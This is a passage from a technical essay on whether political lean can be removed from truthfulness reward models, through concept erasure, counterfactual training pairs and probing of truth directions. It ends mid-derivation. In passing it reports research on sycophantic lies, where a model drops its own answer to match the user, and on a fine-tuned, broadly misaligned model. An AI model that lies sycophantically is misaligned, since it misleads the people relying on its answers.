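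Their experiments cover the cases where a difference is possible. One erased gender and then trained a regularised head to tell whether a biography described a professor. SPLINCE did increasingly better than LEACE as the correlation between profession and gender in the training data grew. Another tested whether Llama models with a frozen output layer would predict "he" or "she" as the next word. The aim was to erase occupational stereotypes but keep factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". Both methods removed nearly all the stereotyping. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. This factor fell to 7.7 with LEACE but only to 13.4 with SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE raised it from 15.7 to 24.3. Preserving a covariance evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as before.

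The analogy with politics is close, since stereotype and fact correspond to ideology and truth, but these are not reward models, and the bias concerns gender rather than partisanship. SPLINCE also produces a longer head and noisier rewards as the truth and partisan directions become more closely aligned. At a cosine of 0.95, the head in the example would be 3.2 times its original length. If the directions coincide, no projection can satisfy both conditions.

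### Erasing politics in practice

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have erased partisanship from a truthfulness reward model and then measured how well the model tells true from false. Researchers have, however, tried LEACE on political content in text-generating models. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) asked whether chat models refuse politically sensitive requests because the requests are harmful or because they are political. They fitted LEACE to 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts on taboo subjects with no political content. They aimed to remove the political dimension, keep whatever made a prompt harmful, and see whether refusals changed. If the erasure works, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt should fall to 50%.

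That design erases information about whether a text is political, whereas a partisan gap depends on which side the text takes. Left- and right-leaning statements about abortion are equally political, so erasing that information need not change the gap. The experiment also measured refusal, so it doesn't show how much erasure would reduce accuracy. A reward-model version would share the problem that LEACE equalises the means exactly only on the texts used to fit it, and 300 prompts are few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a large model's hidden state. TwinViews has far more pairs, but many are near-repeats, so a developer would need to check the partisan gap on topics left out of the fitting.

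## The view that separation must be trained in with counterfactual data

On this view, a truthfulness reward model favours one political side because nothing in its training data showed that ideology shouldn't affect the score. Fulay and colleagues' datasets contained almost no political text, so training never penalised a model for treating left-leaning phrasing as a sign of truth. A projection applied after training removes whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts used to construct it, which may include tone or negation as well as politics. Defenders of this view would instead add training pairs in which ideology varies while truth stays fixed.

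*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument for why more data of the usual kind may not help. Suppose a preference depends on a real quality signal S and an artifact A, such as length, through the sum β_S·S + β_A·A. If A always equals S in the training data, only β_S + β_A affects the predictions. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then fit the data equally well, although only the first pair ignores the artifact. The two models make different predictions only on texts where S and A differ, and the training set has none. Real correlations are rarely perfect, so a large dataset will usually contain some such texts, but the model may still rely on the artifact if they are scarce.

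### What it means for a reward to ignore ideology

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply a definition. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some property Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z then means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

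f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For a reward model, this means that the left- and right-leaning versions of any statement receive the same reward. This condition is much stricter than a partisan gap of zero, which only requires the average rewards to be equal.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition on it directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive the statistical independence that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. They find that the required independence depends on how the texts and labels were produced.

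- If the label came first and shaped the text, an invariant reward is independent of political side among true statements and among false statements separately. Fulay and colleagues' generated facts fit this case, because the group asked for truths and falsehoods and the language models then wrote them.
- If the text came first and the label followed from it, as when fact-checkers rate politicians' existing statements, the answer depends on why side and truth are correlated. If they share an unobserved cause, an invariant reward is independent of side across the whole dataset.
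- If the correlation arises because fact-checkers choose which statements to rate partly by side and truth, the independence again holds within each truth label. This result also requires that the text carry no further information about truth once side and the parts of the text unaffected by side are known.

Suppose that 60% of the left-leaning statements in a dataset are true, compared with 40% of the right-leaning ones, and that a perfect reward model gives 1 to true statements and 0 to false ones. Left- and right-leaning statements with the same truth label get the same score, but the overall averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Forcing those averages to match would make the perfect model worse.

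Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a text encoder, to predict whether an Amazon review was about clothing, whatever the reviewer's sentiment. In this task the label shapes the text, so penalising overall dependence on sentiment was the wrong choice, and it made the predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Another experiment is relevant to the negation in right-leaning TwinViews statements. It used a dataset of sentence pairs in which those containing words like "not" are labelled "contradiction" unusually often. Penalising dependence on negation within each label greatly improved accuracy on the group where the model did worst and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while penalising overall dependence gave no improvement.

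Even the right independence condition does not guarantee invariance, because it describes groups of texts rather than individual ones. Training on pairs of texts that differ only in ideology enforces invariance directly, without the developer having to settle the causal history of the dataset first, but such pairs are hard to get.

### Borrowing answers from other questions

RRM, the method that Liu, Xiong and colleagues propose, builds new training pairs from existing answers instead of rewriting them. It treats anything about a pair of answers as an artifact if it affects the preference regardless of the question. For each question, RRM combines the original better and worse answers with two answers from each of two other questions, which gives 14 new pairs. In eight of them, one of the question's own answers is labeled better than a borrowed one. The other six pair two borrowed answers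 and are labeled ties. If better answers tend to contain bold type, for example, bold type now appears as often in the losing answers as in the winning ones.

The researchers started with 700,000 pairs. They scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, and ended up with 2.4 million pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of the RewardBench 2 described above, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. These reward models compare two answers at once instead of scoring each separately.

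RRM is a poor fit for truthfulness. It treats features of a response that don't depend on the question as artifacts, and by that definition the truth of a statement is partly an artifact. For example, it is true that the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, whatever the question was. Labelling a true and a false response, both taken from other questions, as a tie would train the model to score them equally. The method also ranks a false answer to the question above a true answer to another one. This is sensible for a general assistant, since an irrelevant truth doesn't help the user, but in a truthfulness reward model it would weaken the signal the developer wants to protect. BiasReducer, which edits the reward head, outperformed retraining in its designers' tests, which suggests that retraining is not always worth the effort.

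### Rewriting the answers

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of unwanted attributes, with CROME, which strengthens the influence of wanted ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced CROME, which builds its training data as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
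2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The better version wins the resulting pair.
3. The method places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

For ordinary pairs, CROME uses the Bradley–Terry loss. For ties, if Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss is

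−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0 and grows equally in both directions. CROME never has to name the unwanted attributes. If a more factual rewrite also turns out longer, the tie under the unrelated question discourages the model from rewarding the extra length.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, for reward models with a single score per answer, built on Gemma 2 9B.

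| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| CROME | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

*Results from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained all three models on the same preference data.*

CROME's largest gain is in safety, and it gains less than RRM on hard chat questions. RRM's loss on reasoning did not recur here, but it did with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy fell from 79.3% to 73.4%. None of these categories measures political lean.

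CROME's factuality rewrites are the useful part for a truthfulness reward model. Changing one fact and leaving the style alone produces more closely matched true–false pairs than pairing at random, as in Fulay and colleagues' generated set. CROME's ties under unrelated questions have the same defect as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase. These would suit political wording better, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

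*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) targets named biases instead. Its method, counterfactual fine-tuning, starts with preference pairs in which neither answer shows a given bias, such as jargon or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrites the worse answer to add the bias, and the researchers add a new pair that labels the original better answer as preferred over the rewrite. They then mix these pairs with ordinary examples and fine-tune existing reward models on the combined data.

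Across five biases, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between models and people in how often they preferred the biased answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench accuracy barely changed. Disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4% and about list formatting from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, because the models had not originally favoured these features more than people did.

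That kind of overcorrection would be a serious risk with politics. The biased feature appears in the rejected response of every new pair, so the model can learn that the feature is bad, when it was meant to learn that the feature is irrelevant. If a developer rewrote only false statements in left-leaning language, the reward model could learn that such language signals falsehood, and a left lean would become a right lean. It would be safer to write every statement, true or false, in both left- and right-leaning versions, so that political slant doesn't predict truth.

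### Rewriting twice to cancel the traces

A language model asked to change one property of a text usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for this when measuring how much a reward model responds to a property. They rewrite the text to change the property, then rewrite the result to change it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any polish that rewriting adds should appear in both.

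The researchers tested RATE on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, unasked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and its reward was also −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is zero. Across the dataset, as the researchers added more errors, RATE's estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

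Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the property's effect. Typing errors satisfy the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects them in either direction. Political rewriting may violate it. If the rewriter tends to turn left-leaning proposals into right-leaning objections, as often happens in TwinViews, then it adds negation in one direction and removes it in the other, and RATE's estimate of the effect of ideology would include the effect of negation.

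Bharadwaj and colleagues use RATE to build their test pairs. RATE would also be a better way to measure a truthfulness reward model's lean than comparing separately written statements, provided the instructions ruled out negation. Another approach to the same question is to change the hidden states and leave the text alone.

### Political pairs in text-generating models

*PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying ideology with truth fixed, though it tests language models and does not train them. The study took German claims from news articles, social media and fact-checking datasets, and swapped one noun in each for a politically loaded equivalent, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Two annotators judged that only 930 of the 3,677 pairs, about a quarter, still stated the same fact. Many swaps failed because one word covered a narrower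 category than the other, or because the replaced word was part of a quotation or a name.

Six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, then judged each version true or false. A judgmental word, one with an opinion built in, made all six less likely to call a claim true. The direction of the political shift had a significant effect in only three of the models, and the effect was inconsistent. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. When the researchers asked the models to judge objectively, Llama 3.3 lost its left lean but began to lean right on economic claims.

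These results suggest that some apparent political bias in truth judgments is a reaction to loaded language. A developer who pairs neutral left-leaning wording with loaded right-leaning wording would mostly train the reward model to ignore loadedness. The evidence about political direction is weaker than that about judgmental words, because annotators agreed poorly on which political direction a swap moved a claim (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

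In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) do train on matched political material. They aim to reduce covert bias in a chatbot's answers, such as a detailed critique of Christianity alongside a refusal to criticise Islam. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards.

Half of the prompts train balanced framing. For each topic, Gemini writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning anchor answer. It then places each of the trained model's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) between the anchors, and the reward peaks at 3. The method multiplies this reward by one for helpfulness, so a balanced refusal gets no reward. For the other half of the prompts, the method rewards only helpfulness.

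A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results on pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. Consistency of framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, while the best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 47.4%. The second score, "helpfulness consistency", rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Despite its name, it averages the helpfulness of individual answers and doesn't compare the two sides. The score on a separate benchmark that does compare them rose from 82% to 98%.

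Training on paired political prompts can make a model treat the two sides much more evenly, and the effect carries over to a benchmark with different prompts. But the main results include no measure of factual accuracy, and the design would cause two problems in a truthfulness reward model. It pairs socialism with capitalism, which differ in many ways besides their politics, so fair accounts of them need not have the same tone. It also uses the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer as its target, which is reasonable for framing but may be false on a factual question.

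### Three pairs worked through

Three invented pairs show what counterfactual data could and could not remove from a truthfulness reward model.

| Pair | One version | Other version | Truth | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Most estates owe no federal estate tax. | Most estates owe no federal death tax. | Same | Tie |
| Attribution | From a Democratic senator's newsletter: US unemployment passed 14% in April 2020. | From a Republican senator's newsletter: US unemployment passed 14% in April 2020. | Same | Tie |
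| Cause of warming | Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. | Natural cycles are the main cause of recent global warming. | Differs | Human activity scores higher |

American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax," a loaded term. "Most estates owe no estate tax" and "Most estates owe no death tax" state the same true fact, and labeling them a tie trains the reward model to score them equally. Ties alone are not enough, because a model that gives every statement the same reward satisfies all of them. The developer also needs the false claim that most estates do owe the tax, in both wordings, and pairs that label each true version as better than each false one. With all four statements in the data, only the factual claim predicts which statement is preferred.

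"Estate tax" is the neutral legal name, so the two versions in this pair differ in how loaded they are as well as in political side, which is the problem PolBiX exposes. Adding a version loaded the other way, such as "the tax on inherited fortunes", would help, but the model might still respond to loaded words missing from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that counterfactual examples can fail when they lack diversity.

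**Attribution.** A script can create this pair by swapping the party names, so it needs no rewriting model and has no stray changes in style. The swap would plausibly matter, since *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) varied the politicians named in fixed sentences and found that language models assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones. A reward model trained to treat these pairs as ties would have to judge the claim without using the party as a clue.

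Ignoring who made a claim can make the model less accurate when it can't judge the claim itself, since the speaker may then be real evidence. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor can discard information that would be useful in every setting. Many developers would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid marking down a true statement because of who said it.

**Cause of warming.** No rewrite can turn this sentence into the position associated with the other party and keep it true. The correct label is therefore a preference for the true sentence, and adding the pair strengthens the association between truth and the left-leaning position. If an automatic pipeline generated "the conservative version" and labelled the pair a tie, it would train the reward model to give a falsehood the same score as a truth.

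CROME's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case either. It assumes that the wanted attributes don't cause the unwanted ones, but changing what the sentence says about warming also changes which party it sounds like. A developer can add true claims that appeal more to the right, such as that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. A left-leaning position would then be a less reliable sign of truth across the training set, so the model would gain less from using it as a shortcut. This rebalances the data but doesn't produce a counterfactual version of the warming claim.

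Counterfactual data can therefore remove the influence of partisan vocabulary, named sources and, with suitable pairs, tone, but not the link between a factual claim and the party that accepts it.

The opinions Fulay and colleagues used to measure political lean are easier to label. They have no truth value, so it is defensible to label two opinions a tie when they differ in political position. Sentences that mix an opinion with a factual claim, such as the one about basic income discouraging work, would need splitting first.

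The tie loss barely penalizes a small lean. At the average difference of 0.05 found in the truthfulness reward models, the loss is only about 0.0003 above its minimum of 0.693. RRM's filter would make this worse by discarding every tied pair whose rewards differ by less than about 0.85, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 in probability. A developer who wants to remove a slight but consistent lean would have to keep those pairs and probably give them extra weight.

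### The rewriting model's own lean

One objection is that the language models that write counterfactual pairs have political leanings themselves, so the method may replace one lean with another. Jakob and colleagues generated most of their word pairs with GPT-4o mini and warn that it may have drawn its euphemisms from the left and its dysphemisms (deliberately harsh terms) from the right. Their annotators also leaned left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the anchor answers are lopsided, the trained model learns to treat them as balanced.

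A rewriter's political lean can bias the reward model in the opposite direction. Suppose the rewriter writes left-leaning versions well and right-leaning ones clumsily, and good writing earns 0.2 more reward. If the reward model is trained to score the two versions equally, it has to add 0.2 for right-leaning content. It would then score a right-leaning statement 0.2 higher than an equally well-written left-leaning one.

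When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the rewriter, CROME still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 82.5%, so the gains don't depend on one powerful rewriter. The comparison is weak evidence about political lean, though, because both rewriters come from Google and may lean the same way.

The best reply is to use the rewriting model less. A script can swap party names, and loaded words can come from a list that people from both parties have approved. Tone and whole opinions are hard to change without free rewriting, so for these the developer can have both versions rewritten, as in RATE, so that the rewriter's general habits appear in both. Habits that depend on political direction will remain. To find them, left- and right-leaning readers could check a sample for differences in quality, and the developer could measure the final partisan gap on pairs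 that people wrote without a model's help. The low agreement among PolBiX's annotators suggests that such checks would need many readers per pair, which makes the method much more expensive than its automatic versions.

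## The view that truth and ideology are entangled in the model

The entanglement view denies that a truthfulness reward model has a truth feature that would remain once the ideology was removed, which projection and counterfactual training both assume. A language model learns from text and never checks claims against the world, so the feature a probe identifies as truth could be a mix of how familiar a claim is, how people word it and who tends to make it. If political side is part of that mix, erasing it would change the mix without uncovering a purer truth signal.

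The experiments behind this view all used text-generating models, so applying their results to reward models is an inference.

### The hope of a single truth direction

Much of the case for a separable truth feature rests on *The Geometry of Truth*, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. They ran simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through language models and found a direction in the hidden states that separated the true statements from the false ones. The same direction worked for statements with other topics and sentence structures. If a truthfulness reward model had such a direction, a developer could align the reward head with it, and any remaining political lean would come only from the overlap between the truth direction and the partisan direction.

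*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives further support. The researchers trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Training on simple facts may isolate truth better because fewer other features vary with the label.

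### Where truth directions stop working

The first serious doubts arose when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that earlier truth classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for the cause by training probes at every layer of several models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

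In a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10. They had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, against about 10% for one that doesn't reverse. By layer 12 the two explained equal shares, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse explained more.

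Truth and negation are entangled at one depth in the model and largely separate at another. A reward head takes its input from the last layer, so truthfulness reward models have better prospects than the early failures suggested.

Probes have a more persistent problem with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on lists of five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Performance on arithmetic declined similarly as the number of operations rose. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

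Many political claims, such as whether a tax cut paid for itself, are closer to the five-city lists than to "Paris is in France" because judging them requires combining several facts. If the truth signal is faint on such claims, the reward will depend mostly on whatever other features lie along the head's weights, and political side is an obvious candidate. The most plausible form of entanglement seems to be that the truth signal is clear on easy questions but gets lost among other features on questions where people disagree.

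### Several truth directions at once

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the hopeful and sceptical results by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of truth and others for only one. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to match the user's, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the material did about as well as the best individual probes, so a general truth direction existed even though training on one kind of data hadn't found it.

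Fulay and colleagues trained each of their truthfulness reward models on a single dataset, which should make this problem worst. The models' reward heads may have learned a narrow truth direction mixed with other things when a more general one was available. Training on many kinds of truth together might therefore reduce the political lean without any political data, though nobody seems to have tried it.

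Ying and colleagues also found evidence against entanglement. Using iterative nullspace projection, they extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false with high accuracy across all the domains. If erasing ideology damaged one of these directions, a retrained head could still use the others.

They also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. New probes could still detect the remaining kinds perfectly, but some probes that had previously generalised from one kind to another failed completely. Similarly, if a developer erased ideology, accuracy might hold up on the data used for checking but no longer generalise to other subjects.

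*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model's truth signal changes with the speaker it imitates. Llama 3.3 70B spoke as historical figures such as Darwin, and truth probes scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model on a persona raised the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, by only 0.05. These falsehoods still scored higher than ones the figure would have rejected, so the separation wasn't complete. None of the personas was chosen for its party politics, but the result suggests that a model can adopt a viewpoint without much change in what its hidden states represent as true.

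### Methods that find the most prominent feature

If truth is one feature among many, a method that looks for it without labels may find something else. The best-known such method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It appends "Yes" and "No" in turn to a question about whether a claim is true, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

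(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes the probe toward a confident answer. A probe that tracks truth can satisfy both terms, but so can one that tracks political leaning. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every left-leaning claim, and the reverse for every right-leaning one, both terms are zero even though the probe has learned nothing about truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the structure these terms impose. The researchers conclude from their experiments that unsupervised methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

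Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set truth directly against politics. They used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Knowing a statement's side therefore gives no help in judging its truth. The researchers gave the statements to a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with one of two prompts, asking either whether the statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. They then tried several ways of getting an answer:

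- **Prompting.** The model's probabilities for "True" and "False" supply the answer. The prompt contains no examples, randomly labelled examples, or examples with labels from the model's own earlier rounds (bootstrapping).
- **Unsupervised probes.** These include CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions of each claim vary most.
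- **Easy-to-hard probes.** The researchers train a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to the political statements.
- **Combinations.** One method mixes the CCS loss with the easy labels. Others add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their accuracy on the easy set.

Every method gave answers closer to the stance labels when the prompt asked about political stance, and nearly every method still did when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature, possibly because they draw on many minor components as well as the dominant one. But on a set of news-site comments where the task was to detect sexual explicitness, the PCA ensembles did not avoid the more prominent feature, toxicity.

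The easy-to-hard probe is the closest match to a truthfulness reward model, since both are trained on true and false statements with almost no politics and tested on political ones. The probe was trained on comparisons of numbers, yet it sorts political claims more by side than by truth. This striking result is the best evidence for the entanglement view. However, the reported comparison shows only that the scores follow political stance, not that the left scores higher.

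In a second experiment, Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative opinions, for which there is no truth to find. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this by the share of total score variance that came from differences among the mathematics answers. The share would approach 100% if all the opinions got the same middling score, and would be 50% if the two sets had identical score distributions. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%.

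*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a companion post, adds that bootstrapped prompting eventually classified all the liberal answers as correct. Because each round's labels become the next round's examples, a slight initial lean could plausibly grow until it determined every label. This closely parallels the result for Fulay and colleagues' reward models, except that those models were trained without political examples and their lean stayed small.

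### Steering against hallucination moves political answers

If truth and politics share some of a model's internal mechanisms, pushing the model towards truth should also change its political answers. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested this among many other side effects of steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs by adding a direction or projecting one out. The paper applied five steering methods to three chat models, aiming to reduce hallucination, demographic bias or refusals. It then measured what else had changed, including how often the models agreed with the left-leaning side on 750 items from TwinViews.

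Steering against hallucination moved the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right and up to 28% to the left, relative to each model's unsteered answers. The largest swings came from steering against intrinsic hallucination, in which an answer contradicts a passage in the prompt. This moved Gemma 2 2B to the left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whatever the researchers steered.

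The opposite signs of the shifts matter more than their size. Suppose steering adds a vector α·v to the hidden state, and a linear readout g tracks how left-leaning an answer is. The readout then changes by α(g·v). If the truthful direction pointed left in every model, g·v would always have the same sign, and steering towards accuracy would always push answers left. Instead, steering shifts answers left in some models and right in others. This makes editing risky, since a developer can't predict the side effects in one model from those in another, but it doesn't support the idea of one shared axis on which being truthful means being left-wing.

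Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may cause the interference. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap. Their results also fit a more mundane explanation, that each steering method's estimated direction contains some irrelevant variation. Different methods with the same target produced different side effects in the same model, so at least part of the interference seems to come from how the researchers found the direction.

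There are also reasons to doubt that the experiment changed the model's truthfulness at all. Some of the passages used for intrinsic hallucination deliberately state falsehoods, so the desired answer is faithful to the passage but false, and it contradicts what the model has learned. Under the standard settings, about two thirds of the steered Llama model's written answers to TwinViews weren't valid choices. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the answer options, some of which the model would rarely have produced.

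### Prominence is not inseparability

The main reply to the LIAR result is that a feature that is hard to find without labels can still be easy to separate with them. For example, hidden states might have two uncorrelated coordinates, truth at +1 or −1 and political stance at +3 or −3. Stance has nine times the variance, so the first principal component is stance. A supervised head with weights (1, 0) would still classify every statement correctly without using stance.

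This reply applies to reward models, since they have labels, but only if the labelled data include political variation. In Fulay and colleagues' datasets the stance coordinate would hardly vary, so a head with weights of 1 on truth and 0.2 on stance would fit the training data as well as one with weights of 1 and 0. On political opinions, the first head would produce a partisan gap of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, compared with a truth gap of 2. Prominence therefore matters even in supervised training, because a small stray weight on a prominent feature has a large effect.

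How well the reply holds up on real data depends on the supervised probes that Canavan and colleagues trained as an upper limit in each experiment. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, they gave the probe a target of 0.5 for opinions, and they present the resulting scores as an example of good performance. So the hidden states contain enough information to treat political opinions as neither true nor false. For LIAR, their written results give no separate score for the supervised probe, which leaves open the more important question of whether the hidden states also capture the truth of political claims. A high score would mean that correctness is present but less prominent than stance. A score near chance would suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't linearly represent the truth of these claims, perhaps because it doesn't know the facts. Neither result would prove that truth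 and ideology are inseparable.

The steering results are also less of a problem for a reward head than they seem. Steering changes activations in the middle of a model, and every later layer can amplify or redirect the change. An edit to the reward head comes after those layers, so the developer can calculate its effect on both the truth gap and the partisan gap in advance with a dot product. It also matters little here that Ying and colleagues slightly worsened factual answers when they steered with their general truth direction, because a reward head only has to read a direction. But a dot product on known texts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new ones, and the sycophancy correction in *One Bias After Another* shows that a linear edit to a reward model can remove useful information.

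### What researchers have measured between the directions

In a linear head, entanglement depends on the angle between the truth and ideology directions. Several of these studies measure angles. Poulis and colleagues compare truth directions across layers and prompts, and Ying and colleagues compare them across kinds of truth. But none of the studies reports a cosine or a subspace comparison between truth and ideology.

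Ying and colleagues do supply a suitable measure. They found that the ordinary cosine between two probes predicts poorly whether one will work on the other's data (R² = 0.56), because it gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary. Their Mahalanobis cosine weights each dimension by the covariance Σ of the data,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

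and it predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). If the probes are w_A = Σ⁻¹t for truth and w_B = Σ⁻¹d for partisanship, this equals the cosine between t and d after whitening. That is the number c in the formula √(1 − c²) for the truth signal that survives LEACE.

Some overlap would appear by chance. The 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but fewer than 100 effective ones, so two unrelated probes would typically have a Mahalanobis cosine of at least 0.1. An overlap of 0.1 would reduce the truth signal by only half a percent.

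A developer would have to take this measurement in the finished reward model, since training can change the angles. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger change in a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Its truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original one.

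## The view that the correlation is partly genuine and should not be erased

A large overlap between truth and partisanship in a reward model need not be a defect. If one side's claims in a given set are true more often than the other's, a reward that tracks truth will be higher for that side on average, even if it gives no weight to ideology. Defenders of this view accept that wording, tone and pretraining can also create a partisan lean, but argue that a developer who erases the whole partisan gap also erases the part that reflects accuracy, and so changes what the model rewards. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI systems in general. The quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that pursues neutrality may have to include worse information.

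The argument works the same way whichever side is ahead. Whether either side is ahead in real data is a separate, empirical matter.

### What equal averages do to true claims

Let p1 be the share of left-leaning claims that are true and p0 the share of right-leaning claims that are true. Suppose the reward is m for a false claim and m + d for a true one, whatever its side. The average reward is then m + p1·d for the left and m + p0·d for the right, so

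partisan gap = (p1 − p0)·d.

Now suppose a developer requires the two averages to be equal. If truth still adds d on both sides, the only thing left to adjust is the starting point, m1 for the left and m0 for the right:

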